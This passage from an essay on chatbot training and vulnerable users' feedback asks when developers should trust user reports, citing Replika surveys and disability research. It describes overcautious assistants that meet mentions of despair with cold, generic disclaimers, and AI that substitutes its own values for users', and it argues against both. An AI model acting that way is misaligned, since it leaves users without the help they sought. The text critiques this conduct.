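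Outsiders can also be wrong about whether someone's life is going well. For *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with serious and persistent disabilities, 54% described their quality of life as good or excellent, although most observers would have expected them to be unhappy. An expert who sees a housebound person's nightly conversations with a chatbot as a sad substitute for friendship may be making the same mistake.

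Many vulnerable users say chatbots help them. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika and were lonelier than typical students. About 30 said Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide. In *Large language models as mental health resources* (2025), a survey by Rousmaniere, Zhang and colleagues, most of the Americans with mental health conditions who had used chatbots for support said their mental health had improved.

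If developers treat vulnerable users' praise for a chatbot as a symptom, nothing these users say could count as evidence that it helped. That would be unreasonable even if there were strong evidence that they are worse judges than other people, and so far there isn't.

Discounting these users' feedback could also make the product worse for them, because training would follow everyone else's preferences, as in the Pell Grant example. The assistant would probably respond to any mention of despair with a disclaimer and a phone number. One of Jafari's psychiatrists worried about a response "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". Developers have a reason to accept that outcome, since harmful answers are more likely than useless ones to get them sued.

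Askell and colleagues share part of this concern. They write that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'" and warn that a rule to always recommend professional help could teach Claude to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. Sharma and colleagues worry about users handing their decisions to AI, but they also write that an AI disempowers users when it substitutes its own values for theirs, even with good intentions. Caution and usefulness don't always conflict, though. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 did about as well as its predecessor on user well-being and refused harmless requests at one of the lowest rates among recent models.

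### What users know best

Users are usually the best source on their own experience and goals. They know whether an answer made them feel heard, whether it dealt with what they had asked, and whether they would rather have a blunt prognosis or a gentle one. But they have no special knowledge of whether double vision is a harmless after-effect or how they would have felt without the chatbot. Developers should accept users' reports about their experience and goals, and check their reports about medical facts or the chatbot's effects by other means, such as rubrics, randomised comparisons and questions about later events.

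These checks should apply to everyone. Fricker objects to people losing credibility because of prejudice, and checking a sick person's opinion about stroke symptoms is no insult if a healthy professor's opinion gets the same check. Checking everyone also makes it less important to identify vulnerable users, because whether a medical answer is correct doesn't depend on who approved it. Developers would still need to know something about the user when the right answer depends on the user's circumstances.

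The same distinction helps interpret the evidence for the objection. Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed people about their own quality of life, on which those people have the most authority. The students who credited Replika with stopping their suicidal thoughts can reliably report that the thoughts stopped. Their belief about the cause deserves to be taken seriously, but it is weaker evidence. A survey of current users also leaves out people who quit because the app made them worse. In Fréget's trial, people found their AI conversations pleasant and became lonelier. A developer who believes both findings still has to decide which matters more.

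### Where the reply overrides the user

Even this reply overrides some users. In the simplest case, a user is happy with advice that is factually wrong, and the developer trains the model to stop giving it. With the Swiss patient, the developer would have had to ignore his praise. This is easy to defend because he wanted to avoid a stroke, and the developer would have put that goal ahead of his opinion about how to achieve it.

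Delusions are harder, because the person's goals may depend on a false belief. Someone who thinks a government agency is persecuting them may sincerely want help exposing it. A chatbot that declines to confirm the plot rejects both their account of the facts and the goal that follows from it. That is justified when the belief is clearly false and dangerous, but people have also dismissed true complaints by calling them delusional. A chatbot usually can't investigate, so it should neither confirm the accusation nor pretend to have disproved it. It can still take the fear seriously and help the person find someone who can check.

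The reply is least convincing when a user understands the effects and accepts them. Suppose an isolated woman knows that her nightly conversations with a chatbot make her less likely to go out, but prefers them anyway. A developer that trains the chatbot to encourage her to see friends, because users then score better on a loneliness questionnaire, has put its own view of a good life ahead of hers. Asking what she would endorse on reflection doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone else still has to guess the answer. The developer should tell her what the evidence says and let her choose, unless the danger is severe.

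A model's default behaviour can't satisfy every user, but its developer can give the people affected a say in the standards. Bentley's team did this for its suicide-risk test by asking people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or mental illness to comment on the rubric. Such people are well placed to point out when an answer that experts consider safe would have made them close the chat.
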